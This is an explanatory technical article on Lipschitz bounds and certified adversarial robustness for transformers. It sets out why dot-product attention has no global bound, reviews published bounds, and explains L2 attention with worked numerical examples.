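# Lipschitz-bounded self-attention and certifiably robust transformers

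## What a Lipschitz bound is and how it certifies a prediction

A Lipschitz bound on a neural network is a proven limit on how much its output can change for a given change in its input. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down the underlying inequality in 1864. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), a tutorial on such networks, recounts that machine learning researchers took up the idea after two groups showed, in 2013 and 2014, that tiny alterations to an input can flip a classifier's answer. In images, these alterations can be too small to notice. Training a model on the altered inputs, called adversarial examples, makes it harder to fool, but testing can then establish only that known attacks fail. A developer can use a Lipschitz bound to prove that no alteration below a stated size, known or unknown, changes a given prediction.

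A solver can also certify a prediction by checking a trained network exhaustively, though the computation required grows steeply with the network's size. Randomized smoothing averages predictions over random noise and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. A Lipschitz certificate needs only one ordinary run of the network, but it is hard to build a network whose bound is small enough to be useful. This is hardest for transformers, the design behind current language models and many image models, because standard attention, their central operation, has no Lipschitz bound over all inputs.

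### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The double bars stand for length, here the ordinary Euclidean one: square every entry, add up, take the root. Any larger number also satisfies the inequality, so a proven upper limit on K, a Lipschitz bound, can sit far above the constant itself. A function with K of at most 1 never enlarges a distance and goes by the name 1-Lipschitz.

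Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give simple one-variable examples. The S-shaped function tanh is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1, so two inputs 0.3 apart never produce outputs more than 0.3 apart, and K = 1. The exponential function has no K because it keeps getting steeper as its input grows. Moving the input from 0 to 0.1 raises the output by about 0.1, while moving it from 10 to 10.1 raises the output by more than 2,300, and the increase grows without limit for larger inputs. The square root of |x| has a small slope for large inputs, but it also has no K because it becomes arbitrarily steep near zero.

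For inputs up to 1, the slope of the exponential function never exceeds e, about 2.72, so e is a local bound for that region. A global bound holds for every input. For functions with many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, replaces the slope, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any vector, at any input. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for plain fully connected networks, as Kim and colleagues note, so in practice people compute upper bounds layer by layer.

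### Matrices and stacked layers

Most of a network's arithmetic happens in linear layers, which compute Wx + b from a weight matrix W and a fixed vector b. The outputs for two inputs x and x′ differ by W(x − x′), so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. W turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid whose half-axis lengths are the singular values of W. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is therefore the layer's exact Lipschitz constant.

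A matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5 has a spectral norm of 3. Spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by 3, which reduces the norm to 1 but also shrinks the second factor from 0.5 to about 0.17, even though it was already below 1. An orthogonal matrix avoids this loss because all its singular values equal 1, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths.

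Simple nonlinear functions sit between the linear layers. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The sigmoid has a constant of 1/4 and softmax 1/2, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), which corrects earlier reports of 1 for both.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of stacked layers gives a Lipschitz bound for the whole stack. If one layer multiplies distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together multiply them by at most L₁ · L₂. The bound for ten layers is 1,024 if each has constant 2 but only 1 if each has constant 1, which is why many certifiable networks consist entirely of 1-Lipschitz parts.

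The product of the layers' constants can be much larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, yet the rule gives 2 · 2 = 4. This happens because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, measured this gap on a small image classifier. With ordinary training, their computed bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant. In a second network, trained to keep the bound small relative to its scores, the factor was only 1.42. They estimated the true constant by searching for steep gradients, which can miss the steepest, so the real overestimate may be somewhat smaller.

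### Why residual connections double the bound

Modern networks usually add a layer's input back to its output, computing x + f(x), because very deep stacks train badly otherwise. This raises the Lipschitz bound. If f is K-Lipschitz and the input moves by a distance d, then x moves by d and f(x) moves by up to K · d. In the worst case both move in the same direction, so the bound for the sum is 1 + K. Even if f is 1-Lipschitz, the block has a bound of 2, and f(x) = x attains it, since the block then outputs 2x.

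A transformer layer usually contains two residual connections, one around attention and one around a small feed-forward network, so twelve layers have 24. Even if each f has a Lipschitz bound of 1, the bound for x + f(x) is 2, and the bound for 24 connections in sequence is 2^24, or about 16.8 million. Averaging instead of adding, as in ½x + ½f(x), brings the bound back to 1. But each average also halves the share of the original signal that passes straight through, so almost none remains on that path after 24 connections.

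### From margin to certified radius

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest. The margin m is the gap between that score and the next highest. Suppose the map from the input to the list of scores has Lipschitz bound K, and somebody moves the input by a distance d. The list of scores then moves by at most K · d in Euclidean length. For the prediction to change, the leading score must fall by some amount a and a rival must rise by some amount b, with a + b at least m. But a² + b² cannot exceed (K · d)², and under that limit the sum a + b is largest when a and b are equal, each K · d / √2. The gap can therefore close by at most √2 · K · d, and the prediction is safe as long as

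d < m / (√2 · K).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove the result in this form, using the scores before any final softmax.

With K = 1 and top scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the margin is 0.5 and the radius is 0.5 / 1.414, about 0.35. With the same scores and K = 10, the radius drops to 0.035. Multiplying all scores by ten does not change the radius, because the margin and K both grow tenfold.

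A large margin therefore certifies nothing unless K is known. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, gives the correct class a margin of 10.2, but that margin disappears within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture, although by the formula its margin is only about 0.34.

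Knowing K does not produce margins either, and a network trained in the ordinary way may have certificates close to zero. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore add √2 · c · K to the score of every wrong class during training, where c is the radius they want. This penalizes the network until the correct class leads by that amount. On their small classifier, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. On a 16-layer network that reads photographed house numbers, the median certified radius was only 0.029, and accuracy fell from about 98.3% to 96.4%. They also note that setting c too high leads to a function that gives the same answer to every input, which is stable but useless.

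The certificate is valid only if K is a true upper bound. Power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping too soon makes K too small and the certified radius too large. Invalid certificates have occurred in practice. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one well-known method, and showed a model with certificates at radius 1.58 for 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, even though adversarial examples existed inside that radius.

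### Clean accuracy and certified robust accuracy

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. If a network classifies a picture of a cat as a dog with a wide margin, the certificate guarantees that it will also classify all nearby pictures as a dog. Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy, which is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and certified robust accuracy (CRA), which is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size.

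CRA never rises as the radius grows. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that BRONet, a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network, has 81.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a CRA of 70.6% at radius 36/255, 57.2% at 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. The 11-point drop from clean accuracy to CRA at 36/255 comes from images that the network labels correctly but cannot certify at that radius. Some of these images may still be robust, because a loose K also shrinks the certified radius, so CRA is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

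Lipschitz methods for images are usually evaluated at radius 36/255. Pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, so 36/255 corresponds to 36 of the 255 steps, or grey levels, between the darkest and the brightest value. A perturbation of this size can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it changes each value by about 0.09 of a level. It could also change 1,296 values, under 1% of the image, by one level each. These are small visual changes. Radius 1, common in work on randomized smoothing, is about seven times larger but still changes each value by only two thirds of a level when spread evenly.

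The radius 36/255 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, in which Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) wanted a Euclidean ball with roughly the same volume as the set of changes that move every value of a CIFAR image by at most 2 levels. Equal volume over all 3,072 colour values would actually need a radius near 54/255. Even with equal volume, the two sets would not be interchangeable. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that the overlap between two such sets vanishes as the dimension grows, and bounds the shared fraction by 10⁻⁵⁷⁸ for images of CIFAR's size. A certificate at Euclidean radius 36/255 is therefore no evidence of safety against changes of up to 2 levels in every value.

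### How attention works

A transformer operates on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, and in an image it is usually a small square patch. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer updates these vectors. Attention is the step that passes information between tokens.

The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query and a key, which are used for matching, and a value, which holds the content. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the sequence, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in a key, which keeps the matching scores moderate. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing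 by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's new vector is the average of all the values with these weights.

With the tokens as rows of a matrix X, the whole operation reads

softmax(X W_Q (X W_K)ᵀ / √d) · X W_V,

where d is the length of a key and softmax acts on each row. A transformer runs several such operations side by side, each with its own three matrices and shorter vectors. These are the heads. The layer joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix. A feed-forward network, typically two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them, then processes each token separately.

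If the attention weights were fixed, dot-product attention would be a linear layer whose Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm. But the weights depend on the input X, and attention multiplies them by X again, so the output's rate of change has no upper bound, as Kim and colleagues prove.

### Bounds in different norms

K depends on how one measures distance. Work on images mostly uses the Euclidean length of the whole input, all pixels and colours together. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), who train language models in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, use the max-RMS norm, which is the largest root-mean-square size of any token's vector. Suppose a text has 100 tokens of 256 numbers each. Changing every number by 0.1 is a move of 0.1 in the max-RMS norm and 16 in Euclidean length. Changing only one token's numbers by 0.1 is still a move of 0.1 in the max-RMS norm,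 but only 1.6 in Euclidean length.

Newhouse and colleagues rescale the matrix norm to match, so that a matrix has norm 1 when its spectral norm equals the square root of the ratio of its output width to its input width. When input and output have the same width, a bound of K in the max-RMS norm guarantees only a bound of K · √N in the Euclidean norm for a sequence of N tokens, which is 32 times larger at 1,024 tokens. Papers on transformers use both kinds of bound, and a model with a bound of 10 in one norm cannot be ranked against a model with a bound of 10 in the other. For text, a change in a token's vector need not correspond to any change of wording. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that measures distance by counting edits to the text instead.

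## Why standard dot-product attention has no global bound

Kim and colleagues prove that dot-product attention, whose weights depend on the tokens it averages, has no Lipschitz bound over all inputs. The result holds for any number of heads and every p-norm, including the Euclidean norm, the sum of absolute changes and the largest single change, as long as none of the layer's weight matrices is zero.

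### The proof for one-dimensional tokens

The value and output matrices are linear maps with finite Lipschitz constants, so Kim and colleagues set them aside and study the weighted average alone. In the simplest case each token is a single number, x₁ to x_N. The score between token i and token j is a · x_i · x_j, where the number a combines the query and key weights. Softmax turns token i's scores into weights P_i1 to P_iN, and the token's new value is

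f_i = P_i1 · x₁ + … + P_iN · x_N.

The diagonal entry J_ii of the Jacobian is the rate at which f_i changes when x_i alone changes. Differentiating gives

J_ii = P_ii + a · Var_i + a · P_ii · x_i · (x_i − f_i).

The first term, P_ii, appears because x_i is one of the averaged values. Var_i is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, which is the weighted average of their squared distances from their weighted mean, f_i. It appears because a change in x_i changes the score of each token j at the rate a · x_j. When a is positive, increasing x_i moves weight from tokens with small values to tokens with large ones, and this shifts the average further when the tokens are more spread out. The last term appears because x_i occurs twice in the token's score with itself, a · x_i².

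Now set x_i to 0. All of token i's scores are then 0, whatever the other tokens are, so each weight is 1/N. The last term disappears and leaves

J_ii = 1/N + a · Var,

where Var is the ordinary variance of the N tokens. Nothing limits how far apart the other tokens lie, so the variance can be as large as one likes, and J_ii grows with it. One unbounded entry is enough to finish the proof, because the size of a Jacobian in any p-norm is at least the size of each of its entries.

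If tokens are vectors, a covariance matrix replaces the variance. Its diagonal contains the variance of each coordinate, and the same choice of a zero token makes the matrix unbounded. Kim and colleagues also checked this numerically by using an optimiser to search for the input at which dot-product attention is steepest. The slope it found kept growing without levelling off.

### An example with three tokens

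With tokens 0, t and −t and a = 1, the first token's weights are 1/3 each. The weighted mean, which is the token's new value, is 0 because t and −t cancel. The variance is 2t²/3, so the token's diagonal entry in the Jacobian is 1/3 + 2t²/3. The table shows how the new value changes when the first token moves from 0 to 0.01 and the other two stay fixed.

| t | Diagonal entry | First token's new value after the move |
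|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 67 | 0.67 |
| 100 | about 6,667 | 57.5 |

After the move, the first token's scores with the other two are 0.01 · t and −0.01 · t. At t = 1 these are 0.01 and −0.01, so the softmax weights stay almost equal. At t = 100 they are 1 and −1, and the weights change from a third each to 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The average jumps because two thirds of the weight is now on a token of value 100. The entry grows with t² because the size of the tokens determines both how fast the scores change and how far the average moves for a given change in the weights. Softmax does not cause this growth, since its output never moves more than half as far as the scores do.

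The new value changes steeply only while the first token is close to zero. It always stays between −t and t, and at t = 100 it has already reached 99.3 when the first token is at 0.05, so it can hardly increase further. If the first token is at 1, its scores are 1, 100 and −100, nearly all the weight is on one token, and small changes have almost no effect. The slope is therefore large where a token's scores are nearly tied and the tied tokens are far apart, and large tokens alone are not enough. Kim and colleagues suggest that ordinary transformers may train unstably when some inputs are near zero and others are large.

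Some transformers add a constant, called a bias, to each query and key, but Kim and colleagues show that this only moves the tie from the zero token to another one. If the query is x + 5, a token at −5 has a query of 0, so its scores with all tokens are equal. With tokens −5, t and −t, the diagonal entry is 1/3 + 2t²/3 + 50/9, slightly more than without the bias. For vector tokens, such a point exists whenever the query matrix has full rank, as nearly every matrix does. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) points out that a bias on the keys has no effect. It adds the same amount to all of a token's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output.

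### Inputs of limited size

The proof that no global bound exists needs tokens of unlimited size. If every token stays inside a fixed closed range, a bound exists, because the slope varies continuously with the input and so has a maximum on that range. *On the Regularity of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2021) gave an early proof of this and estimated the constant.

Kim and colleagues are cautious about restricting inputs to a bounded range. This guarantees that a bound exists, but the bound can be too large to be useful for certification. In the three-token example, limiting tokens to the range from −10 to 10 still leaves a Lipschitz constant of at least 67, and a range from −100 to 100 leaves at least 6,667. The range also differs from layer to layer, since each layer's inputs depend on the weights of the layers before it. Passing all inputs through a sigmoid would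 force them into the same range, but a sigmoid is almost flat for large inputs, so the gradients can shrink to nearly zero during training.

Most transformers already limit the size of the tokens that reach attention by normalising them, either before each attention layer or after each residual connection. RMSNorm, a common version, rescales each token's vector to a fixed length and then multiplies every entry by a learned factor. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the vector's entries and adds a learned offset. Castin and colleagues observe that both keep tokens within some distance R of zero, where R depends only on the learned parameters. A bound for tokens of length at most R therefore applies to any text or image input. However, it covers only the attention step, and normalisation itself has a steep slope for tokens near zero.

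### Bounds from sequence length and token size

Castin and colleagues work out how large the constant is for a single attention head that receives n tokens, each a vector of Euclidean length at most R. Let V be the value matrix and A the product of the query and key matrices, divided by the square root of the key length. With double bars for the spectral norm, their bound is

K ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖² · R⁴ · (n + 1) + n ).

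Their theorem has 4n + 1 where this formula has n + 1, but their proof gives the smaller number. They also prove the bound for masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in models that generate text. When ‖A‖R² is large, the bound is close to √3 · ‖V‖ · ‖A‖ · R² · √n, so it grows with the square of the token size and the square root of the sequence length.

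The √n factor arises because many tokens can attend to the same one. Suppose all n tokens put their whole weight on one token and V leaves vectors unchanged. If that token moves by a distance d, all n outputs move by d, and the Euclidean length of the total change is √n · d. To show that this can happen, Castin and colleagues construct inputs in which n − 1 tokens form a single cluster that attends to the one remaining token. At such inputs the slope is at least √(n − 1)/2, as long as n is below a limit that grows exponentially with R². With the values they measured in real models, this limit is far above any sequence length in use. A long sequence does not always have a large slope, since the slope is 1 for any n when all tokens are identical.

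The growth with R² is also real. Castin and colleagues extend the three-token example to n tokens, with one at zero and the rest split evenly between R and −R along one direction, and the slope there is close to R². They prove that both effects reach full strength together only for sequences whose length grows exponentially with R², not for ordinary lengths. For the three tokens 0, 10 and −10, the formula gives 346, about five times the 67 in the table, but the formula also has to cover every other arrangement of three tokens in the same range.

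Another bound, which treats the tokens as a cloud of points, does not depend on the sequence length n. It takes the form ‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · e^(2‖A‖R²). Because of the exponential, it exceeds 10¹⁰ times ‖V‖ at ‖A‖R² = 10, where it is smaller than the √n bound only for sequences of more than 10¹⁷ tokens.

A further theorem of Castin and colleagues limits the slope for almost all arrangements of tokens as the tokens grow, but it does not help with certification. They fix an arrangement and multiply all its tokens by a growing factor. If each token has one best match, meaning a single token with which its score is highest, the slope eventually settles at or below ‖V‖ · √n and no longer depends on the size of the tokens. This happens because softmax puts all the weight on the best match, and small changes no longer alter the weights. Arrangements with ties fill zero volume, so a randomly drawn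 input has none. However, the three-token example is one of the excluded arrangements, and because the slope is continuous, it is also large at all inputs close enough to that example. A certificate has to cover those inputs, since an attacker would look for them.

Castin and colleagues also measured slopes on real text, running BERT and GPT-2 on passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and a set of news articles, cut into pieces of 2 to 100 tokens. In BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the slope grew roughly with the fourth root of n. A text 16 times as long then has about twice the slope, while the worst case would allow four times. On inputs built to make the slope steep, it grew with √n, as in the theory. In the trained GPT-2, the slope could grow even faster than √n. The bound still holds there because the tokens also became larger as the text became longer, so R changed along with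 n.

### Bounds from the attention weights

The bound of Castin and colleagues depends on the sequence length and on how large the tokens and weight matrices are, but not on the attention weights. Yet the attention weights strongly affect the slope. In the three-token example, the same head is very steep when a token's scores tie and almost flat when one score is far ahead. Accounting for this effect requires the slope of softmax at given attention weights.

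Suppose softmax produces the weights s₁ to s_n. If score i rises slightly, weight i rises at the rate s_i(1 − s_i), and the other weights fall by the same total because the weights sum to 1. The absolute rates of change add up to 2s_i(1 − s_i), which is at most 1/2, with equality when s_i = 1/2. In *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, Nair (2025) uses this sum to derive a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 for the norm that adds up absolute changes and, by symmetry, for the norm that takes the largest change. An interpolation inequality extends this bound to every p-norm in between, including the Euclidean norm. The constant cannot be smaller. Nair takes ten scores, two at 0 and eight at −20, so that two weights are almost exactly 1/2, and finds inputs whose distance softmax multiplies by about 0.49999995.

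The constant of 1 in many earlier papers is valid but makes every bound that uses it twice as large as necessary. Nair also mentions a paper that used 1/4. This is more serious because a certificate computed with too small a constant can be false.

The constant 1/2 is the worst case over all weights. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the slope of softmax at particular weights. If p₁ is the largest weight and p₂ the second largest, the Euclidean slope is at most

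p₁ · (1 − p₁ + p₂).

The formula gives a slope of 1/2 when two weights are each one half, almost 0 when one weight is almost 1, and 1/n when all n weights are equal. In ViT-L, a large vision transformer, it overestimated the true slope by 3.5% on average, while 2p₁(1 − p₁), which follows from the sum above, overestimated it by 85%.

Yudin and colleagues then bound the Jacobian of a whole attention head at a given input X:

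‖J(X)‖ ≤ ‖V‖ · ( ‖P‖ + 2 · ‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · s ).

P is the matrix of attention weights, and s is the largest softmax slope in any of its rows. ‖P‖ accounts for the effect of moving the averaged tokens while the weights stay fixed. It is 1 when all weights are equal, and it reaches √n when every token attends only to the same token. The other part of the bound accounts for the change in the weights.

For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the first token's weights are 1/3 each, so s is 1/3. With ‖X‖² = 200 and ‖P‖ about 1.1, the bound is 134, twice the true slope of 67. If the first token moves to 1, nearly all its weight goes to the token at 10, s falls to about 0.00025, and the bound falls to 1.5.

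Either bound can be the smaller one. Suppose there are 196 tokens, the number of patches ViT-L makes from an image, and V has norm 1. If all attention weights are equal, the bound of Yudin and colleagues is at most 1 + 2R²‖A‖, while that of Castin and colleagues is about 24 · R²‖A‖. But if even one token splits its weight evenly between two others, and all the tokens point in nearly the same direction, the bound of Yudin and colleagues rises to roughly 196 · R²‖A‖. Both bounds hold at any input within the range, so one can compute both and use the smaller.

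In practice, using the attention weights seems to tighten the bound a good deal. Yudin and colleagues ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs through ViT-L, and their bound was lower than the earlier ones in every head of every layer. The earlier bound from the training method Specformer grows with the square of the number of tokens and is very loose at 196 tokens. Part of the gap with Castin and colleagues' bound may arise because Yudin and colleagues quote it with 4n + 1, which makes it about twice as large as the proof requires.

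The same caveat applies to their second formula, ‖V‖ · √n · (1 + 2R²‖A‖), which leaves out the attention weights and which they present as a constant-factor improvement on Castin and colleagues' bound. With 196 tokens, R²‖A‖ = 100 and ‖V‖ = 1, it gives 2,814, while the earlier bound gives 4,853 with 4n + 1 and 2,431 with n + 1. The new formula improves on the n + 1 version only when R²‖A‖ is small or the sequence is very short.

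### What a local bound can certify

The formula of Yudin and colleagues gives the slope at one input, but a certificate must cover every input between the original and the altered one. In the three-token example, at the tokens 1, 10 and −10, the bound is 1.5 and the first token's new value is almost exactly 10. Moving the first token by 1, to 0, changes its new value to 0. The slope at the starting point would suggest a change of 1.5, but the output moves by 10 because the first token enters the steep stretch around zero.

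A valid certificate needs a bound on the largest slope in a region around the input. Yudin and colleagues note that continuity gives such a bound in a neighbourhood of X, but one still has to choose the neighbourhood and bound the attention weights throughout it. The formula of Castin and colleagues avoids this work because it depends only on the length of the longest token. Within distance 1 of the tokens 1, 10 and −10, no token is longer than 11, so the formula gives a bound of 419 for the whole region. This bound is valid but about 280 times the slope of 1.5 at the region's centre.

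The region also limits how far a certificate reaches. If K is a bound for all inputs within distance r of the original and m is the margin, the prediction is safe up to the smaller of r and m / (√2 · K), because K may not hold beyond r. With a margin of 2 and a bound of 10 within distance 0.1, the formula gives 0.14, but the certificate stops at 0.1. A larger region can shrink the certificate. If the bound within distance 0.2 is 20, the formula gives only 0.07. The best r is the one at which the two limits are equal.

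In a deep network, the region has to be tracked through the layers. If the first layer has a bound of 50 in a region of radius 0.1, the inputs to the second layer can lie anywhere within a radius of 5, so the second layer needs a bound for that larger region. After a few layers, the region can cover every input that normalisation allows, which leaves only the bound for all tokens of length at most R.

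For real language models that bound is very large. Castin and colleagues measured a lower bound on ‖A‖R² in BERT and GPT-2 and found values of roughly 100 to 1,000. Even at 100, with 100 tokens and a V of norm 1, their formula gives about 1,740 for a single head. Multiplied over twelve layers, that is more than 10³⁸, before counting the other heads, the residual connections, the feed-forward layers or the slope of normalisation. Dividing any realistic margin by such a number gives a certified radius too small to be useful. The true constant may be far smaller, but a certificate requires a proven bound.

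Regularisers built on local bounds are meant to reduce these numbers during training. One can also divide the output of each attention layer by its bound, which makes the layer 1-Lipschitz for all inputs of the permitted size. Castin and colleagues consider this promising for vision transformers, where the number of tokens is fixed. For text, where the length varies, the divisor would have to be the bound that does not depend on n, and they expect the layer to lose most of its expressive power on shorter sequences. Even at a fixed length, a layer divided by a bound as large as the one calculated for BERT and GPT-2 could barely change its input. A head with V of norm 1 produces vectors of length at most R, so after division by 1,740 it could change a token of length R by at most 0.06% of that length.

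## L2 attention, which compares tokens by distance

The output of dot-product attention changes sharply with its input where a token's scores are nearly tied and the tied tokens lie far apart. Kim and colleagues avoid this combination by scoring tokens by distance, so a distant token gets almost no weight. They call this L2 attention, after the L2 norm, or Euclidean length. Its Lipschitz bound holds for tokens of any size.

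### The attention rule

With the tokens as rows x₁ to x_N, the score between token i and token j is

−‖x_i W_Q − x_j W_K‖² / √d,

the negative squared distance between token i's query and token j's key. As before, d is the key length and softmax turns the scores into weights. Multiplying out the square gives twice the dot product of query and key, minus the squared length of each. The query's length is the same in all of a token's scores, so it cancels in the softmax. L2 attention is therefore dot-product attention with a penalty on long keys, and it costs about the same to compute. In a five-layer model, one pass through the training data took 108 seconds with L2 attention and 110 with dot-product attention.

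For the tokens 0, t and −t again, with query and key weights of 1, the first token's score is 0 with itself and −t² with each of the others. The diagonal entry of the Jacobian is now the token's weight on itself plus twice the variance. It is 1.42 at t = 1, peaks at 1.65 near t = 1.35, and is almost exactly 1 at t = 10 and t = 100. With dot-product attention, it is 67 at t = 10 and 6,667 at t = 100. The two outer tokens still have equal scores at t = 100, but those scores are 10,000 below the first token's score with itself, so they get practically no weight.

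### Why queries and keys share one matrix

The bound requires W_Q and W_K to be tied, meaning they are the same matrix. A token's query then equals its own key, so its score with itself is 0, the highest possible, and distant tokens score lower.

If the query and key matrices are not tied, a token's query can be far from every key, including its own. Suppose tokens are single numbers, W_Q is 2 and W_K is 1, and the two tokens are 100 and 300. The first token's query is 200 and the keys are 100 and 300, so both scores are −10,000. Each token gets half the weight, and the first token's new value is 200. If the second token moves from 300 to 300.01, its score falls by 2, its weight drops to 0.12, and the first token's new value drops to about 124. Kim and colleagues prove that such equal scores are possible at any distance whenever the key matrix has full rank and differs from the query matrix.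 The slope then grows with the square of the distance, as in dot-product attention.

Tying also prevents a token from giving any other token more weight than it gives itself, so at most half of its weight can go to any one other token. A dot-product head can put nearly all of a token's weight on a different token.

### The extra matrix in each head

Tying is not enough for a bound when a head's queries and keys have fewer dimensions than the tokens, as they do in most transformers. The head then ignores some directions, and tokens can be far apart in those directions even when the distance it measures is small. Suppose the tokens have two coordinates and the head compares only the first. For the tokens (0, 0), (1, 1000) and (−1, −1000), the measured distances are 1 and 2. Moving the first token by 0.01 along the first coordinate shifts a little weight between the other two, which changes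 the second coordinate of the average by about 8.5. Replacing 1000 with a larger number can make this change arbitrarily large.

Kim and colleagues therefore multiply the averaged tokens by the matrix A = W_Q W_Qᵀ / √d, so that a head computes

P · X · A · W_V,

where P holds the attention weights. A removes every direction that the head does not compare, such as the second coordinate in the example. Kim and colleagues see little harm in this, because the freely trained value matrix W_V follows directly after. It does mean that a head can pass on only information that it also uses to match tokens.

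### The two bounds

To bound the slope, Kim and colleagues take a token's scores, drop the minus signs and average them with the attention weights. This gives the average squared distance, on the head's scale, from the token to whatever it attends to. They show that it can never exceed the number c that solves

φ(c) = N − 1, with φ(x) = x · e^(x + 1).

One distant token contributes almost nothing to this average because its weight shrinks much faster than its squared distance grows, but many tokens at the same distance can add up. For N = 1,024, c is 4.44. The average reaches this value when the other 1,023 tokens all have a score of −5.44 and together hold 82% of the weight. With more tokens, the group can be further away and still hold most of the weight, but c grows slightly more slowly than the natural logarithm of N. For about a million tokens, c is only 10.5.

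The first bound uses the infinity norm, in which the size of a change is the largest change in any single number. For one head with output matrix W_O, it is

K ≤ (4c + 1/√d) · ‖W_Q‖ · ‖W_Qᵀ‖ · ‖W_Vᵀ‖ · ‖W_Oᵀ‖,

where the double bars stand for the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix. The bound in the Euclidean norm, with spectral norms, is

K ≤ √(N/d) · (4c + 1) · ‖W_Q‖² · ‖W_V‖ · ‖W_O‖.

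With several heads, the first bound uses the largest matrix norms among the heads, and the second uses the square root of the sum of (‖W_Q‖² · ‖W_V‖)² over the heads. The printed theorem has ‖W_Q‖ instead of ‖W_Q‖² in the second bound, but the proof gives the square. The two versions agree when ‖W_Q‖ is 1, but when it is 3 the printed bound is three times too small, and a certificate based on it could be false. Both bounds also hold for masked attention, as long as each token attends to itself.

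In both formulas, 4c accounts for changes in the weights, half from moving the token itself and half from moving the others. The first bound grows like log N. The second grows like √N · log N because Kim and colleagues bound the change in each token's output separately and then combine the N bounds into one Euclidean length. The first bound can still be larger, because an orthogonal 64 × 64 matrix has a spectral norm of 1 but its rows can have absolute sums of up to 8.

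### What the bound allows in a deep network

For a single 64-dimensional head with spectral norms of 1 and N = 1,024, the Euclidean bound is (32/8) · (4 · 4.44 + 1), or about 75. A then has a norm of at most 1/8, so the head's output is at most an eighth as long as its longest input token. A value matrix with norm 8 would undo this shrinkage and raise the bound to 600. For dot-product attention with 1,024 tokens and a V of norm 1, the formula of Castin and colleagues gives about 5,500 at ‖A‖R² = 100, the low end of what they measured in BERT and GPT-2. This is roughly nine times the L2 bound of 600, and the ratio is far larger when tokens are larger.

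A bound of 75 is still too large to stack. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), which uses a Lipschitz-regularised form of attention to detect unfamiliar inputs, gives a bound for a complete transformer layer:

η₁ · η₂ · (1 + L) · (1 + 1.129 · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖).

L is the bound for attention, W₁ and W₂ are the feed-forward matrices, η₁ and η₂ are the constants of the two normalisation steps, and 1.129 comes from the nonlinear function. With L = 75 and all the other constants and norms equal to 1, the layer's bound is 162. Three such layers together have a bound of about 4.2 million, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of less than two millionths. Changing one pixel by one grey level is a change of 0.004, more than 2,000 times that radius.

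Assuming a Lipschitz constant of 1 for normalisation is also optimistic. LayerNorm divides by √(variance + ε), where the variance is taken over the token's entries and ε is a small number. When those entries are almost equal, its slope can be near 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 0.00001. Kim and colleagues prove that LayerNorm has a finite constant, but their bound, which they describe as loose, grows with both 1/√ε and the width of the token.

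### How tight the bounds are

Kim and colleagues tested the infinity-norm bound on a single head with one-dimensional tokens and all weights equal to 1. For sequence lengths N from 100 to 1,000, an optimiser searched for the steepest input from 50 random starting points. The steepest slopes it found grew with log N at nearly the same rate as the bound, so the bound's growth rate seems to be right. The slopes stayed below the bound, either because the search missed steeper inputs or because the constant in front of log N is too large.

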